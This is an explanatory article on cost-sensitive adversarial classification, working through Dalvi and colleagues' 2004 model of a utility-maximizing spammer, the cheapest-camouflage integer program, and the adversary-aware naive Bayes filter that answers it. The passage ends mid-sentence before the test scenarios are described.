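# Cost-sensitive adversarial classification and the utility-maximizing spammer

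## Spam filters, and why spammers change their messages

Adversarial classification is the study of classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes, when some inputs come from people who want them misclassified. Email spam is the usual example. A filter sorts incoming mail into spam and legitimate mail, and a spammer whose messages are blocked can reword them until the filter lets them through. Changing a malicious input so that a trained classifier labels it innocent is called evasion. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes the contest as a game in which each mistake has a cost for the filter's owner and each alteration has a cost for the spammer. The spammer therefore alters a message only when getting it delivered is worth more than the alterations cost. The same kind of contest occurs in fraud detection, computer intrusion and web search, though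 the paper's experiments covered only spam.

### An email as a list of features

Filters of that period represented each email as a list of features, or measured properties. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) gave every word in their mail collection a position in the list, with a 1 if the message contained the word and a 0 if it did not. These entries did not record word order or meaning. They added about 35 hand-picked phrases, such as "be over 21", and about 20 non-text properties, such as the hour of arrival and whether the sender's address ended in .edu. Then they kept the 500 features that carried the most information about whether a message was junk. On 251 messages that had arrived after the training mail, adding the phrases and non-text properties raised the share of junk caught from 94.3% to 98.3%.

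Their method was naive Bayes, which Dalvi and colleagues later designed attacks against. Bayes' rule calculates the probability that a message is spam from how common spam is and how often spam and legitimate mail each show this exact combination of features. Nobody can directly count how often each combination occurs, because almost no combination of 500 features has occurred before. The "naive" step is to treat the features as independent within each class. The probability of the combination is then a product of single-feature probabilities, which are easy to count.

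The independence assumption is false, since words like "Nigerian" and "bank" tend to appear together. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, observed that the resulting probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1, but they tend to rank inputs correctly from less to more suspicious.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a message with features x₁, x₂ and so on,

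log [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

The left side is the log-odds that the message is spam. Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution, positive if the feature is more typical of spam and negative if it is more typical of real mail. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

This example filter looks at three words and uses invented frequencies and natural logarithms. Half of all mail in the example is spam, so the first term on the right is zero.

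| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Contribution if present | Contribution if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 40% | 5% | +2.08 | −0.46 |
| click | 30% | 3% | +2.30 | −0.33 |
| meeting | 2% | 20% | −2.30 | +0.20 |

A message with "free" and "click" but without "meeting" scores 2.08 + 2.30 + 0.20 = 4.58, which corresponds to odds of 98 to 1 that it is spam. If the sender adds the word "meeting" and leaves the sales pitch unchanged, the last term changes from +0.20 to −2.30, the total drops to 2.08, and the odds fall to 8 to 1.

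Spam can get past a filter by accident if it contains words from the recipient's ordinary mail. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) printed a spam that had got past his own filter because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and a friend's name. A sender who knew which words his filter associated with ordinary mail could have added them on purpose.

### What a mistake costs

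At odds of 8 to 1, the padded message is still much more likely to be spam than not, so whether it gets through depends on the filter's threshold, which in turn depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A false positive is a legitimate email that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a spam that it passes. Graham thought that for most users a false positive is ten times worse than a false negative, but the difference can be much larger or very small. *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* breaks the expected cost of blocking real mail into the chance of the error, the chance that the recipient later finds the message in quarantine, and the value of the message.

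Cost-sensitive learning is the practice of making decisions with such differences in view. Its basic tool is a utility matrix, a table of what each outcome is worth to the filter's owner. This is one of the three that Dalvi and colleagues used:

| | Message is spam | Message is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks it | +1 | −10 |
| Filter passes it | −1 | +1 |

Let p be the probability that a message is spam. Blocking it has an expected utility of p − 10(1 − p), and passing it has −p + (1 − p). Blocking is better when 2p > 11(1 − p), that is, when the odds of spam exceed 5.5. In general, the odds threshold is the utility of passing a legitimate message minus that of blocking it, divided by the utility of blocking a spam message minus that of passing it. The other two matrices raise the penalty for blocking legitimate mail to 100 and 1000, which raises the threshold to 50.5 and 500.5.

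On the log scale, the three thresholds are 1.70, 3.92 and 6.22. The original three-word message scores 4.58, so it fails the first two and passes the third unchanged. Adding "meeting" lowers its score to 2.08, so it passes the second as well. A filter whose owner is careful not to block real mail is therefore easier to evade, even before anyone designs an attack.

Elkan's general principle is that it can be best to act as if one class were true even when the other is more probable. A bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably genuine. Conversely, a spam filter with a threshold of 50.5 delivers a message that is 98% likely to be spam. Elkan also showed that a two-class matrix of this kind, whatever its four entries, affects decisions only through a single number, the threshold.

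In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) used λ for the number of spam messages let through that are together as bad as one real email blocked. They chose its value according to what the filter does with blocked mail. If the filter deletes it, λ = 999, which matches the 99.9% certainty that Sahami and colleagues had required. If the filter returns it and asks the sender to try again at a private address, they thought λ = 9 was reasonable, or λ = 1 if the recipient doesn't mind the extra work for the sender.

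They tested on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. In the best configurations, the filter caught about 83% of the spam at λ = 1 and about 63% at λ = 999. It blocked no real messages at λ = 999. Blocking even one would have made it worse than no filter, because at that setting one blocked real message counts for more than letting in all 481 spams. They concluded that a naive Bayes filter was not safe enough to delete mail unsupervised.

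None of this settles what the right costs are. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" Spam Filtering*, complained that researchers set them ad hoc, and argued that only the person reading the mail can estimate them. Costs can also easily be inconsistent. Elkan's example is a well-known German credit dataset, published with a matrix in which turning down a good borrower costs 1 and turning down a bad one costs 0. The two entries should be equal, because the bank keeps its money in both cases. The error came from measuring one cost against what the bank had and the other against what it might have earned. The costs a researcher assigns to a spammer deserve some suspicion too, since even a bank's own costs are this easy to get wrong.

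### Ordinary drift, and change that the filter causes

Everything so far assumes that future mail will resemble the training set. Fawcett, then at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories, argued in his paper that it does not, and that researchers who treated spam as a fixed set of texts to classify had addressed only part of the problem.

Some changes in spam have nothing to do with filters. In April 2003 spammers sent huge numbers of offers for playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted". The campaign soon ended, and its vocabulary was no longer useful for predicting spam. In an archive of spam from 2002, Fawcett found that "nigeria" and "lagos" surged in the eighteenth week of the year, during a wave of bank-account scams, and that "christmas" surged around Christmas.

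The proportion of spam also changes. One user's daily records over a month showed spam making up between 32% and 90% of the mail. That range changes the first term of the log-odds formula by nearly 3, more than the 2.5 change from the word "meeting". Machine-learning researchers call all such changes concept drift.

Fawcett then gave what he called a separate reason for drift, which is that spammers change their messages to get past filters. Early spam had subject lines like "MAKE MONEY FAST!", and mail programs began to catch them. When filters began scanning the body of the message for "viagra" and "click here", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" and put invisible HTML comments in the middle of words. Some filters began to strip out this clutter and count it as further evidence of spam. Spammers who knew that filters weighed words padded their messages with common English ones.

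The playing cards would have arrived under any filter, but nobody would have written "v.ia.g.ra" if no filter had been checking for the correct spelling. Under ordinary drift, P(x | spam) depends on the date, whereas here it also depends on the deployed classifier. Dalvi and colleagues proposed a new approach because learners built for concept drift allow the data to change over time, but not as a function of the classifier.

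Graham more or less held that the reason spam changes hardly matters as long as the filter keeps retraining. A Bayesian filter learns disguised spellings by itself, and they are then stronger evidence of spam than the plain words, because no legitimate sender uses them. To beat such a filter, spammers would have to make their messages indistinguishable from the recipient's legitimate mail.

The argument works for misspellings but is weaker for padding, since "meeting" does occur in honest mail. Retraining on padded spam makes the word less useful to the spammer, who can then switch to another. Last week's mail is a fair guide to next week's in the case of playing cards, but a poor one in the case of padding, because installing the retrained filter leads spammers to change their padding. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reports that deliberate changes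 to messages can still manipulate email filters, and identifies convincing AI-written spam as a further threat.

Later papers differ in how broadly they define the changes they study. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) reserves the term "adversarial drift" for change that affects only the malicious class, depends on the deployed classifier and aims to defeat it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) covers any case in which deploying a model changes the data it will encounter, and treats strategic adaptation as a special case. Its analysis assumes that the same model provokes the same response each time it is deployed. Spammers who learn new tricks between deployments would break that assumption.

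It is hard to tell the two kinds of change apart in live data, because both can occur at once and an ordinary drift detector shows only that the data has changed. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) proposed an experiment that ignores the real classifier for some inputs and labels them by an arbitrary checkerboard pattern, which is flipped at regular intervals. If inputs become more or less common in a region depending on the label assigned there, the predictions are causing the change.

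The method worked well on artificial data, with false alarms in 0 to 20% of runs. The researchers simulated the drift because they knew of no real dataset in which anyone had established it. To run the experiment, a mail provider would have to misfile some customers' mail on purpose, which may be one reason such data are scarce.

### Distances and norm balls

Much later work on attacks against classifiers, especially image classifiers, leaves out prices and gains and instead limits the distance between an input x and its altered version x'. The Lp distances are a family of such measures that includes L1, L2 and L∞. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the features of x and x'. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The L∞ distance is the largest absolute difference in any one feature. A norm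 ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x.

Suppose an image has three pixels with brightnesses 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and an attacker changes them to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. The absolute differences are 0.3, 0.4 and 0, so the L1 distance is 0.7, the L2 distance is 0.5 and the L∞ distance is 0.4. If each ball has radius ε = 0.45, the altered image lies inside the L∞ ball but outside the other two. For an email whose features are all 0 or 1, the L1 distance is the number of words the attacker added or removed.

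A ball of this kind serves as a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do, and is still commonly used. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) describes the conventional L1 case, in which an attacker may change an image in any way that keeps the total absolute change within a budget and every pixel within its legal range. This definition doesn't account for what the attacker stands to gain, or whether some pixels are harder to change than others.

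The 2004 model gives the spammer a cost for each change to a message and a payoff for getting it past the filter, while the norm-ball model only limits how far the attacker can change an input. It is unclear how well the costs describe a real spammer, since a researcher has to make them up. It is also unclear whether the norm ball is a separate idea or a special case of a cost function, in which every unit of change costs the same and every input is worth the same to the attacker.

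## The spammer's choice of which changes to pay for

The spammer in the 2004 game starts with a message they would like to send unchanged. If the filter would pass it, they send it. If the filter would block it, they can either pay for changes that get it through or send it anyway and have it blocked. Dalvi and colleagues worked out which option the spammer should choose for any message, given the spammer's costs and the filter's weights.

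### When a change pays

The spammer has a utility matrix of the same kind as the filter owner's. A delivered spam is worth U_A(pass, spam), which is positive, and a blocked one is worth U_A(block, spam), which is zero or negative. The two entries for legitimate mail are zero, because the spammer doesn't care what happens to other people's mail. The spammer's expected utility is

U_A = Σ P(x, y) · [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

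x is an original message, y is its true class, and P(x, y) is how often that combination occurs. A(x) is the version the spammer sends, C(A(x)) is the filter's decision about that version, and W(x, A(x)) is the cost of changing x into A(x). The sum runs over all possible messages. Spammers can't alter legitimate mail, so for those messages A(x) is x and the cost is zero.

The spammer wants the rule A that maximizes this sum. The filter has already learned its weights and doesn't react while the spammer is deciding, so altering one message affects only that message's term. The spammer can therefore treat each message separately and ignore how common it is.

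Leaving a blocked spam alone yields U_A(block, spam). Disguising it successfully as x' yields U_A(pass, spam) − W(x, x'). The disguise is the better choice when

W(x, x') < U_A(pass, spam) − U_A(block, spam) = ΔU_A

The right-hand side is the gain. In the paper's tests, a delivered spam was worth 20 and a blocked one 0, so the gain was 20. If a spammer also lost 5 each time a filter caught a message, perhaps because the mail provider then closed the account, the gain would be 25. The spammer's matrix therefore affects the choice only through a single number, the gain. Elkan found much the same for the filter owner's matrix, which also matters only through one number.

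The worst outcome for the spammer is to pay for changes and still have the filter block the message. A spammer who knows the filter exactly always avoids this, either by paying for enough changes to get the message past the filter or by making none.

The modification cost is a sum of separate costs, one for each feature:

W(x, x') = Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, x'ᵢ)

Leaving a feature unchanged has no cost. The cost of changing one can represent work or lost sales. Dalvi and colleagues remarked that a spammer won't alter an email so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. Adding up the costs of the changes is a simplification, because it gives the tenth irrelevant word the same cost as the first, although ten might put off a buyer who would have overlooked one.

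### What the spammer knows

To find the lowest-cost changes that will get a message past the filter, the spammer has to know how the filter weighs each word. Dalvi and colleagues assumed complete information on both sides. The spammer knows the threshold, which features the filter measures and how much each one counts, and the filter's owner knows the spammer's costs and gain. They also assumed that the spammer believes the filter is an ordinary naive Bayes classifier that its owner has not adjusted for altered spam.

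These assumptions are slightly in tension, since an owner who knows what a spammer pays for each word has evidently thought about spammers. But the second assumption prevents a regress in which the spammer allows for the filter's reply, the owner allows for that, and so on. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, described the result as the first two steps of best-response play, in which each player takes the action that serves it best given what the other does. The spammer responds to a standard filter, and the owner then responds to that spammer.

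The alternative was to look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side wants to abandon. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists in a simplified game where each change either costs one unit or is impossible, but they expected the general case to be intractable.

They conceded that complete information is unlikely in practice, but thought it plausible that each side could roughly guess the other's figures. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), which restates the model, describes the assumption of complete information as unrealistic in security settings.

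### The cheapest disguise

Let gap(x) be the log-odds that message x is spam minus the logarithm of the filter's threshold. The filter blocks the message if the gap is positive. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent and adds up one contribution from each, so changing feature i from xᵢ to a new value v lowers the log-odds by the same amount, ΔLOᵢᵥ, whatever else the spammer changes.

In this example, a new message is 3.0 log-odds over the threshold. The figures are invented, and "meeting" has a different weight than in the earlier three-word filter. The spammer can choose from four possible changes.

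| Change | Reduction in log-odds | Cost | Reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "meeting" | 1.5 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Add "regards" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Add "attached" | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Replace "free" | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.33 |

No single change is enough. Of the sixteen possible combinations, including making no change at all, these are the ones worth looking at:

| Combination | Total reduction | Total cost | Does the filter pass it? |
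|---|---|---|---|
| "meeting" and "regards" | 2.4 | 2 | No |
| "regards" and replacing "free" | 2.9 | 2.5 | No |
| "meeting" and replacing "free" | 3.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| All three added words | 3.1 | 3 | Yes |
| "regards", "attached" and replacing "free" | 3.6 | 3.5 | Yes |

The lowest-cost disguise, at 2.5, is to add "meeting" and replace "free". Dalvi and colleagues called this version the minimum cost camouflage of the message. A spammer with a gain of 4 makes both changes and nets 1.5. A spammer with a gain of 2 would lose 0.5 by making them, so sends the message unaltered, and the filter blocks it.

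The filter owner's caution also affects this decision. Suppose the owner raises the odds threshold from 5.5 to 50.5 to protect legitimate mail. The log threshold rises by 2.2, which shrinks the gap from 3.0 to about 0.8. Adding either "meeting" or "regards" now closes the gap at a cost of 1, so the spammer with a gain of 2 starts disguising messages too.

For the general problem, let δᵢᵥ be 1 if the spammer changes feature i to value v, and 0 otherwise. The spammer must solve

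minimize Σᵢ Σᵥ Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) · δᵢᵥ

subject to Σᵢ Σᵥ ΔLOᵢᵥ · δᵢᵥ ≥ gap(x), and Σᵥ δᵢᵥ ≤ 1 for each feature i

The first line is the total cost. The first constraint requires the reductions to close the gap, and the second stops the spammer from giving one feature two values. Only features that the filter measures appear, because changing any other feature would add cost without helping to close the gap. Every δ must be 0 or 1, and the total cost and constraints use weighted sums of the δs, so this is an integer linear program. The spammer solves it and then compares the minimum cost with ΔU_A.

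### Why the search is hard, and how rounding helps

A spammer can check every combination of four possible changes by hand, but 500 yes-or-no features, the number that Sahami and colleagues kept, have about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ combinations. Dalvi and colleagues noted that finding the best combination is NP-hard because it contains the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit.

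All four changes in the example together remove 5.1, which is 2.1 more than the spammer needs, and cost 4.5. The spammer can therefore save money by dropping changes whose reductions total no more than 2.1. This is a knapsack problem in which each change's reduction is its weight, its cost is its value, and the bag's capacity is 2.1. The best choice is to drop "regards" and "attached", which together weigh 1.6 and save 2, leaving a cost of 2.5.

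The same translation works in reverse, so a method that solved every spammer's problem quickly would also solve every knapsack problem quickly. It would also prove that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is easy to solve. Most researchers believe this is false, but nobody had settled the question when Maier (2026) wrote about it in late November in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*.

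One shortcut is to make the change with the biggest reduction per unit of cost, then the next, until the message passes. This is exact when all changes cost the same, as in one of the 2004 tests, where the spammer could only add words, at one unit each. When costs differ, it can fail. It gives the right answer in the example, but if the message were only 2.3 over the threshold, it would select "meeting" and the replacement at a cost of 2.5, when "meeting" and "regards" would be enough at a cost of 2.

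For other costs, Dalvi and colleagues rounded the log-odds to whole numbers of some small unit and used dynamic programming, which means solving small versions of a problem once and reusing the answers. In units of a tenth, the example message needs a reduction of 30, and the four changes supply 15, 9, 7 and 20. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of removing at least w tenths using only the first i changes in the table. If w is zero or less, the cost is 0. If w is positive and no changes are left, the task is impossible and the cost is infinite. Otherwise the spammer has two options for change i, and F(i, w) is the cheaper of them:

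- skip it, at a cost of F(i − 1, w)
- make it, at its own cost plus F(i − 1, w minus its reduction)

A feature that can take several new values has one option for each.

The last change is replacing "free". If the spammer skips it, the three added words must remove all 30 tenths. Together they remove 31 and cost 3. Replacing "free" costs 1.5 and leaves 10 tenths, which adding "meeting" can remove alone for 1. This brings the total to 2.5, which is less than 3, so F(4, 30) = 2.5.

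The program saves time because many combinations lead to the same smaller problem. With 500 yes-or-no features and a gap of 30 tenths, it has at most 15,000 pairs of i and w to solve, each with two options. In general, the running time is at most proportional to the rounded gap times the total number of values the features can take.

This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because each extra decimal place of precision multiplies both the rounded gap and the amount of computation by ten. *Even Faster Knapsack via Rectangular Monotone Min-Plus Convolution and Balancing* (2024) explains that knapsack itself is NP-complete, but Bellman's dynamic program solves it quickly when the numbers are small integers.

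Rounding too coarsely can make the spammer choose changes that don't get the message past the filter. If the spammer rounds to the nearest half, adding "regards" appears to reduce the gap by 1.0 instead of 0.9. Adding it and replacing "free" then seems to close the gap exactly, at a cost of 2.5, the same as the true optimum. But the real reduction is 2.9, so the filter blocks the message. The spammer can avoid this by using a finer unit, or by rounding every reduction down, which sometimes leads to a slightly higher cost than necessary.

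Some methods now round the costs instead. In *Robustifying Sparse Matrix Multiplication*, Bringmann and Nakos (2026) solve a knapsack problem as one step in multiplying large matrices. In their version, the items are sorted into bundles, and the goal is to choose exactly one item from each bundle at the lowest total cost while keeping the total weight under a limit. The spammer's problem has this form if each feature is a bundle and "no change" is a free item in it. An item's weight is then the log-odds it leaves in the message, shifted so that no weight is negative.

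The algorithm finds a selection that respects the weight limit and costs at most 1 + ε times the minimum, and its running time grows almost in proportion to the number of items. A spammer who uses it gets a disguise that is certain to pass the filter but may cost slightly more than necessary. If ε is 1% and the spammer gains 4 by passing, the extra cost could make the spammer wrongly give up only when the cheapest disguise costs between about 3.96 and 4.

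All of this assumes that the filter's score is a sum of separate contributions. With such a filter, the spammer can at least find out easily whether any disguise exists, by making every helpful change and checking the score. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, studied classifiers that add up the outputs of many decision trees, where the effect of one change can depend on others. They proved that even finding an input with the opposite label is NP-complete for these classifiers. Rounding wouldn't help the attacker, because the proof uses only small whole numbers.

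Researchers used a general-purpose integer programming solver on the problem, and it found exact answers in acceptable time for models that recognize handwritten digits. The method also allows a separate cost for each feature. NP-hardness is therefore weak protection for a filter. Unless P = NP, it rules out a method that is fast on every instance, but the attacker only needs one that is fast on the instances that come up.

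### Messages not worth disguising

The spammer can often tell that a message isn't worth disguising before finding the lowest-cost way to disguise it. Suppose the best available change removes r log-odds per unit of cost. Then closing the gap costs at least gap(x)/r. Dalvi and colleagues turned this into a pruning rule in which the spammer leaves the message alone if r is less than gap(x)/ΔU_A.

In the example the best rate is 1.5, from "meeting", so any disguise must cost at least 3.0/1.5 = 2. The rule eliminates every spammer whose gain is below 2. At a gain of exactly 2 the two sides are equal, and since the lemma requires a strict inequality, the algorithm goes on to the full search and finds the true minimum of 2.5. (It could safely have stopped at a tie, because a disguise that costs the whole gain leaves no profit.)

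The bound is crude because it assumes the spammer can repeat the best change, when adding "meeting" works only once. A tighter bound lets the spammer make part of a change for the same fraction of its cost. The spammer would then add "meeting" at a cost of 1 and make three quarters of the replacement at a cost of 1.125, for a total of 2.125. The real disguise can't cost less than this, so sorting the changes by their rates is enough to show that a spammer with a gain of 2 would lose by disguising the message.

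A second pruning rule helps when many changes have the same cost. Among changes that cost 1, the spammer should prefer those with the largest reductions, so it should consider "attached" only after "meeting" and "regards". Once the changes at the top of a list are enough to close the gap, the search can ignore the rest of that list.

With these rules, the spammer's algorithm averaged under 5 milliseconds per email in two of the three 2004 tests. In the third, where adding a word cost 0.1 per letter, it averaged around 500 milliseconds, and the slow messages were those with log-odds above 50. The first pruning rule may not have helped much there. A five-letter word costs 0.5 under that scheme, so if it removes 1.5 from the gap, its rate is 3 per unit of cost. With a gain of 20, one such word is enough to keep the rule from eliminating any message with a gap of 60 or less.

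Lower bounds on cost are useful against other classifiers too. In *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) represented an attacker's options as a network in which each point is a version of the input and each link is an alteration with a cost. The cheapest attack is the cheapest route to a version that the classifier gets wrong. They calculated that even for a toy Twitter bot detector that uses an account's age and number of replies, an exhaustive search could take 36 years at a billion steps per second. They used a search algorithm called A*, which explores the most promising routes first, based on an estimate of the remaining cost. If the estimate is a lower bound (never above the true remaining cost), the route A* returns is provably the cheapest.

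### Stopping at the threshold

The spammer calculates whether to attack, which changes to make and when to stop. These are separate decisions that depend on different things, and other models of attackers differ in only some of them.

The gain affects only whether the spammer attacks. It doesn't appear in the integer program, so a spammer with a gain of 400 would disguise the example message exactly as one with a gain of 4 would. A spammer with a larger gain therefore disguises more messages, but none more thoroughly. Kantchelian and colleagues kept the search for the lowest-cost changes but left out the gain, so their attacker always goes ahead, however high that cost is.

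The choice of changes depends on their costs and on the filter's weights. If replacing "free" cost 2.5 instead of 1.5, perhaps because the substitute led to fewer sales, the cheapest way past the filter would be to add all three words, at a total cost of 3. The spammer with a gain of 4 would still attack, but with a quite different message.

The spammer in this model stops changing the message as soon as the filter would pass it, because the payoff is the same 4 however far below the threshold the message scores. The disguised example ends up 0.5 below the threshold only because the changes are discrete.

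Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, thought it a poor strategy to make only the smallest change that gets past the filter, because the filter's owner can defeat it by moving the threshold slightly. Their attacker instead looks for the version that the classifier gets wrong with the highest confidence, within a maximum distance of the original. They suggested that for spam, this limit might be the number of words a spammer can change before the message loses its meaning. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, divided current evasion attacks into the same two kinds, minimum-norm attacks, which seek the smallest change that works, and fixed-budget attacks, which cause as much error as they can within a set limit.

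Suppose an attacker of the second kind has a budget of 4 for the example message. The most damaging changes they can afford are "meeting", "regards" and the replacement of "free", which lower the score by 4.4 at a cost of 3.5. This puts the message 1.4 below the threshold, compared with 0.5 for the utility-maximizing spammer's message. If the filter is as expected and delivery is worth 4, the extra word reduces the profit from 1.5 to 0.5. If the owner has since lowered the log threshold by 0.6, the attacker's message still gets through, but the filter blocks the utility-maximizing spammer's message, and that spammer loses the 2.5 spent on changes.

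Stopping at the threshold makes sense only for a spammer who knows where it is. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) reports wide agreement that attacks which fool one classifier with high confidence are more likely to fool another that the attacker hasn't seen, although they need more modifications. With a gain of 4, adding "regards" as an extra precaution is worth its cost of 1 if it raises the chance of delivery by more than 25 percentage points.

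The 2004 program can accommodate a cautious spammer fairly easily. Kulynych and colleagues let their attacker choose a level of confidence and then find the cheapest way to reach it. In the example, a spammer who insists on ending at least 1.0 below the threshold needs a reduction of 4.0, which costs at least 3.5. A spammer with a gain of 3 would pay 2.5 for the minimum reduction but not 3.5 for the larger one, so insisting on the margin stops them from attacking.

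Dalvi and colleagues gave their spammer no such margin, so its behaviour is easy to predict. Anyone who knows the costs, the gain and the filter's weights can compute how the spammer will disguise a given message, and the filter's response depends on this calculation.

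## The filter's reply and the 2004 tests

If a filter's owner can predict how a spammer will disguise any message, the owner can also work backwards from a message that has arrived to the originals it might have come from. Dalvi and colleagues built an "adversary-aware" filter that does this and tested it on two collections of email. In two of the three test scenarios, it caught about as much disguised spam as an ordinary naive Bayes filter catches when spam is undisguised. But it lets through much of the spam that arrives undisguised, a weakness that follows from its equations.

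### Working back to the originals

The spammer can't alter legitimate mail, and the proportion of spam stays the same, so when a message x' arrives the owner has only one figure in Bayes' rule to revise. This is P_A(x' | spam), the share of spam that looks like x' once the spammer has finished with it. Equation 8 of the paper is

P_A(x' | spam) = Σ P(x | spam) · P_A(x' | x, spam), summed over all messages x

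Each term is the probability that the spammer starts with x, multiplied by the probability that they turn x into x'. The spammer in this model always takes the best option, so the second probability is either 1 or 0. Equation 9 keeps only the originals for which it is 1:

P_A(x' | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over all x with A(x) = x'

One of those originals may be x' itself, and equation 10 separates it from the rest:

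P_A(x' | spam) = Σ P(x | spam) + I(x') · P(x' | spam), with the sum now leaving out x'

I(x') is 1 if the spammer would send x' unchanged, either because the standard filter passes it or because no disguise is worth its cost. Otherwise, I(x') is 0.

The probabilities P(x | spam) describe spam before spammers disguise it. The owner estimates them with naive Bayes and therefore needs training mail that no spammer has tampered with. Dalvi and colleagues explicitly assume that such mail is available and that every spammer follows the optimal strategy.

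The rest is the usual cost-sensitive comparison. Let S be P(spam) · P_A(x' | spam) and let L be P(legitimate) · P(x' | legitimate). The filter blocks the message if the first of these is larger than the second:

- utility of blocking = S · U_C(block, spam) + L · U_C(block, legitimate)
- utility of passing = S · U_C(pass, spam) + L · U_C(pass, legitimate)

The first line of the paper's Algorithm 3 contains an error. In the paper's notation, + means "spam" or "block" and − means "legitimate" or "pass". The line ends with U_C(−, +), the utility of passing a spam, but it should end with U_C(+, −), the utility of blocking a legitimate message. As printed, and with the utilities used in the tests, the algorithm would block any message more likely to be spam than not, however large the penalty for losing legitimate mail. The error looks like a misprint, because equation 4, the general formula that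 the algorithm applies, has the entries in the right places.

### The example message, seen from the other side

In the earlier example, a spammer with a gain of 4 added "meeting" and replaced "free", lowering the message's score from 3.0 log-odds above the standard filter's threshold to 0.5 below it.

The owner of an adversary-aware filter asks which original messages this spammer would have turned into the one that arrived. If the only possible changes are the four in the earlier table, there are three such originals, plus the message itself, unchanged. Suppose that "meeting" is missing from spam nine times as often as it is present, and that spam contains "free" ten times as often as the substitute (these frequencies are also invented).

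| Original | Cheapest way past the standard filter | Cost | Frequency in unaltered spam, relative to the message that arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has "free", lacks "meeting" | Add "meeting" and replace "free" | 2.5 | 90 |
| Has "free" and "meeting" | Replace "free" | 1.5 | 10 |
| Has the substitute, lacks "meeting" | Add "meeting" | 1 | 9 |
| Has the substitute and "meeting" | Send it as it is | 0 | 1 |

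The frequencies add up to 110, so after the spammer's changes this message is 110 times as common in spam as the filter would estimate from the training mail. Adding the logarithm of 110, which is 4.7, to the score moves the message from 0.5 below the threshold to 4.2 above it, so the filter blocks it.

The message's score rises because a large amount of ordinary-looking spam now lands in the same place, just on the safe side of the old threshold. No word in the message has become more suspicious by itself.

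### Making the sum manageable

With 500 yes-or-no features, the owner can't work out what the spammer would do with every possible original message. Dalvi and colleagues proved several results that narrow the search.

Their Lemma 5.1 uses the fact that an optimal spammer never makes an unnecessary change. If the spammer made a particular change, undoing it alone must push the message back over the threshold. In the example, removing "meeting" leaves the message 1.0 over, and restoring "free" leaves it 1.5 over, so the spammer could have made either change. If the message also contained a word that lowered its score by only 0.3, it would still pass without that word, so the spammer can't have added it.

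Under Theorem 5.2, if x' is the lowest-cost disguise for an original message, it is also the lowest-cost disguise for every version with only some of the changes made. If one of those versions had a lower-cost disguise, the spammer could have changed the original to that version and then to the other disguise, at a lower total cost than x'. The proof requires the costs to satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it by way of a third value. Dalvi and colleagues thought this held in most real domains, since a spammer can always make the change in two steps.

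The theorem lets the owner test changes one at a time. For each feature the lemma doesn't rule out, the owner undoes the change to that feature alone and runs the spammer's algorithm on the result to see whether it produces x'. If it doesn't, no original that differs from x' in that feature can lead to x', even if it differs in other features too. Only combinations of changes that pass this test remain as candidates.

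Theorem 5.4 then brackets the sum without listing the combinations. Let rᵢ be the frequency in unaltered spam of x' with surviving change i undone, relative to the frequency of x' itself. (If a feature could have had several earlier values, rᵢ adds them up.) The first term of equation 10, divided by P(x' | spam), lies between

Σ rᵢ and Π (1 + rᵢ) − 1

The lower bound counts only originals that are one change away from x', and the upper bound counts every combination. In the example, r is 9 for "meeting" and 10 for "free", so the bounds are 19 and 109. The upper bound is exact for a spammer with a gain of 4. The lower bound is exact for a spammer with a gain of 2, because disguising the message in the first row of the table has a cost of 2.5, which exceeds that gain.

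If the lower bound is enough for blocking, the filter can block the message without further work, and if even the upper bound isn't enough, it can safely pass the message. Here the lower bound is enough, because 19 plus 1 for the message itself makes 20, which raises the score by 3.0, to 2.5 over the threshold. If only the upper bound is enough, the owner can search all the combinations when there are few of them. Dalvi and colleagues found that in practice they could use the lower bound alone, and their filter's reply took under 5 milliseconds per message on average in all three scenarios.

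### What the tests found

One of the two collections was Ling-Spam, with the same 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams that Androutsopoulos and colleagues had used. The other, Email-Data, had 789 spams and 642 legitimate messages, 370 about conferences and 272 about jobs. Dalvi and colleagues split each collection into ten parts for cross-validation and tested the filter on each part after training it on the other nine.

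The spammer's gain was 20 throughout. The scenarios differed in which changes the spammer could make and what they cost:

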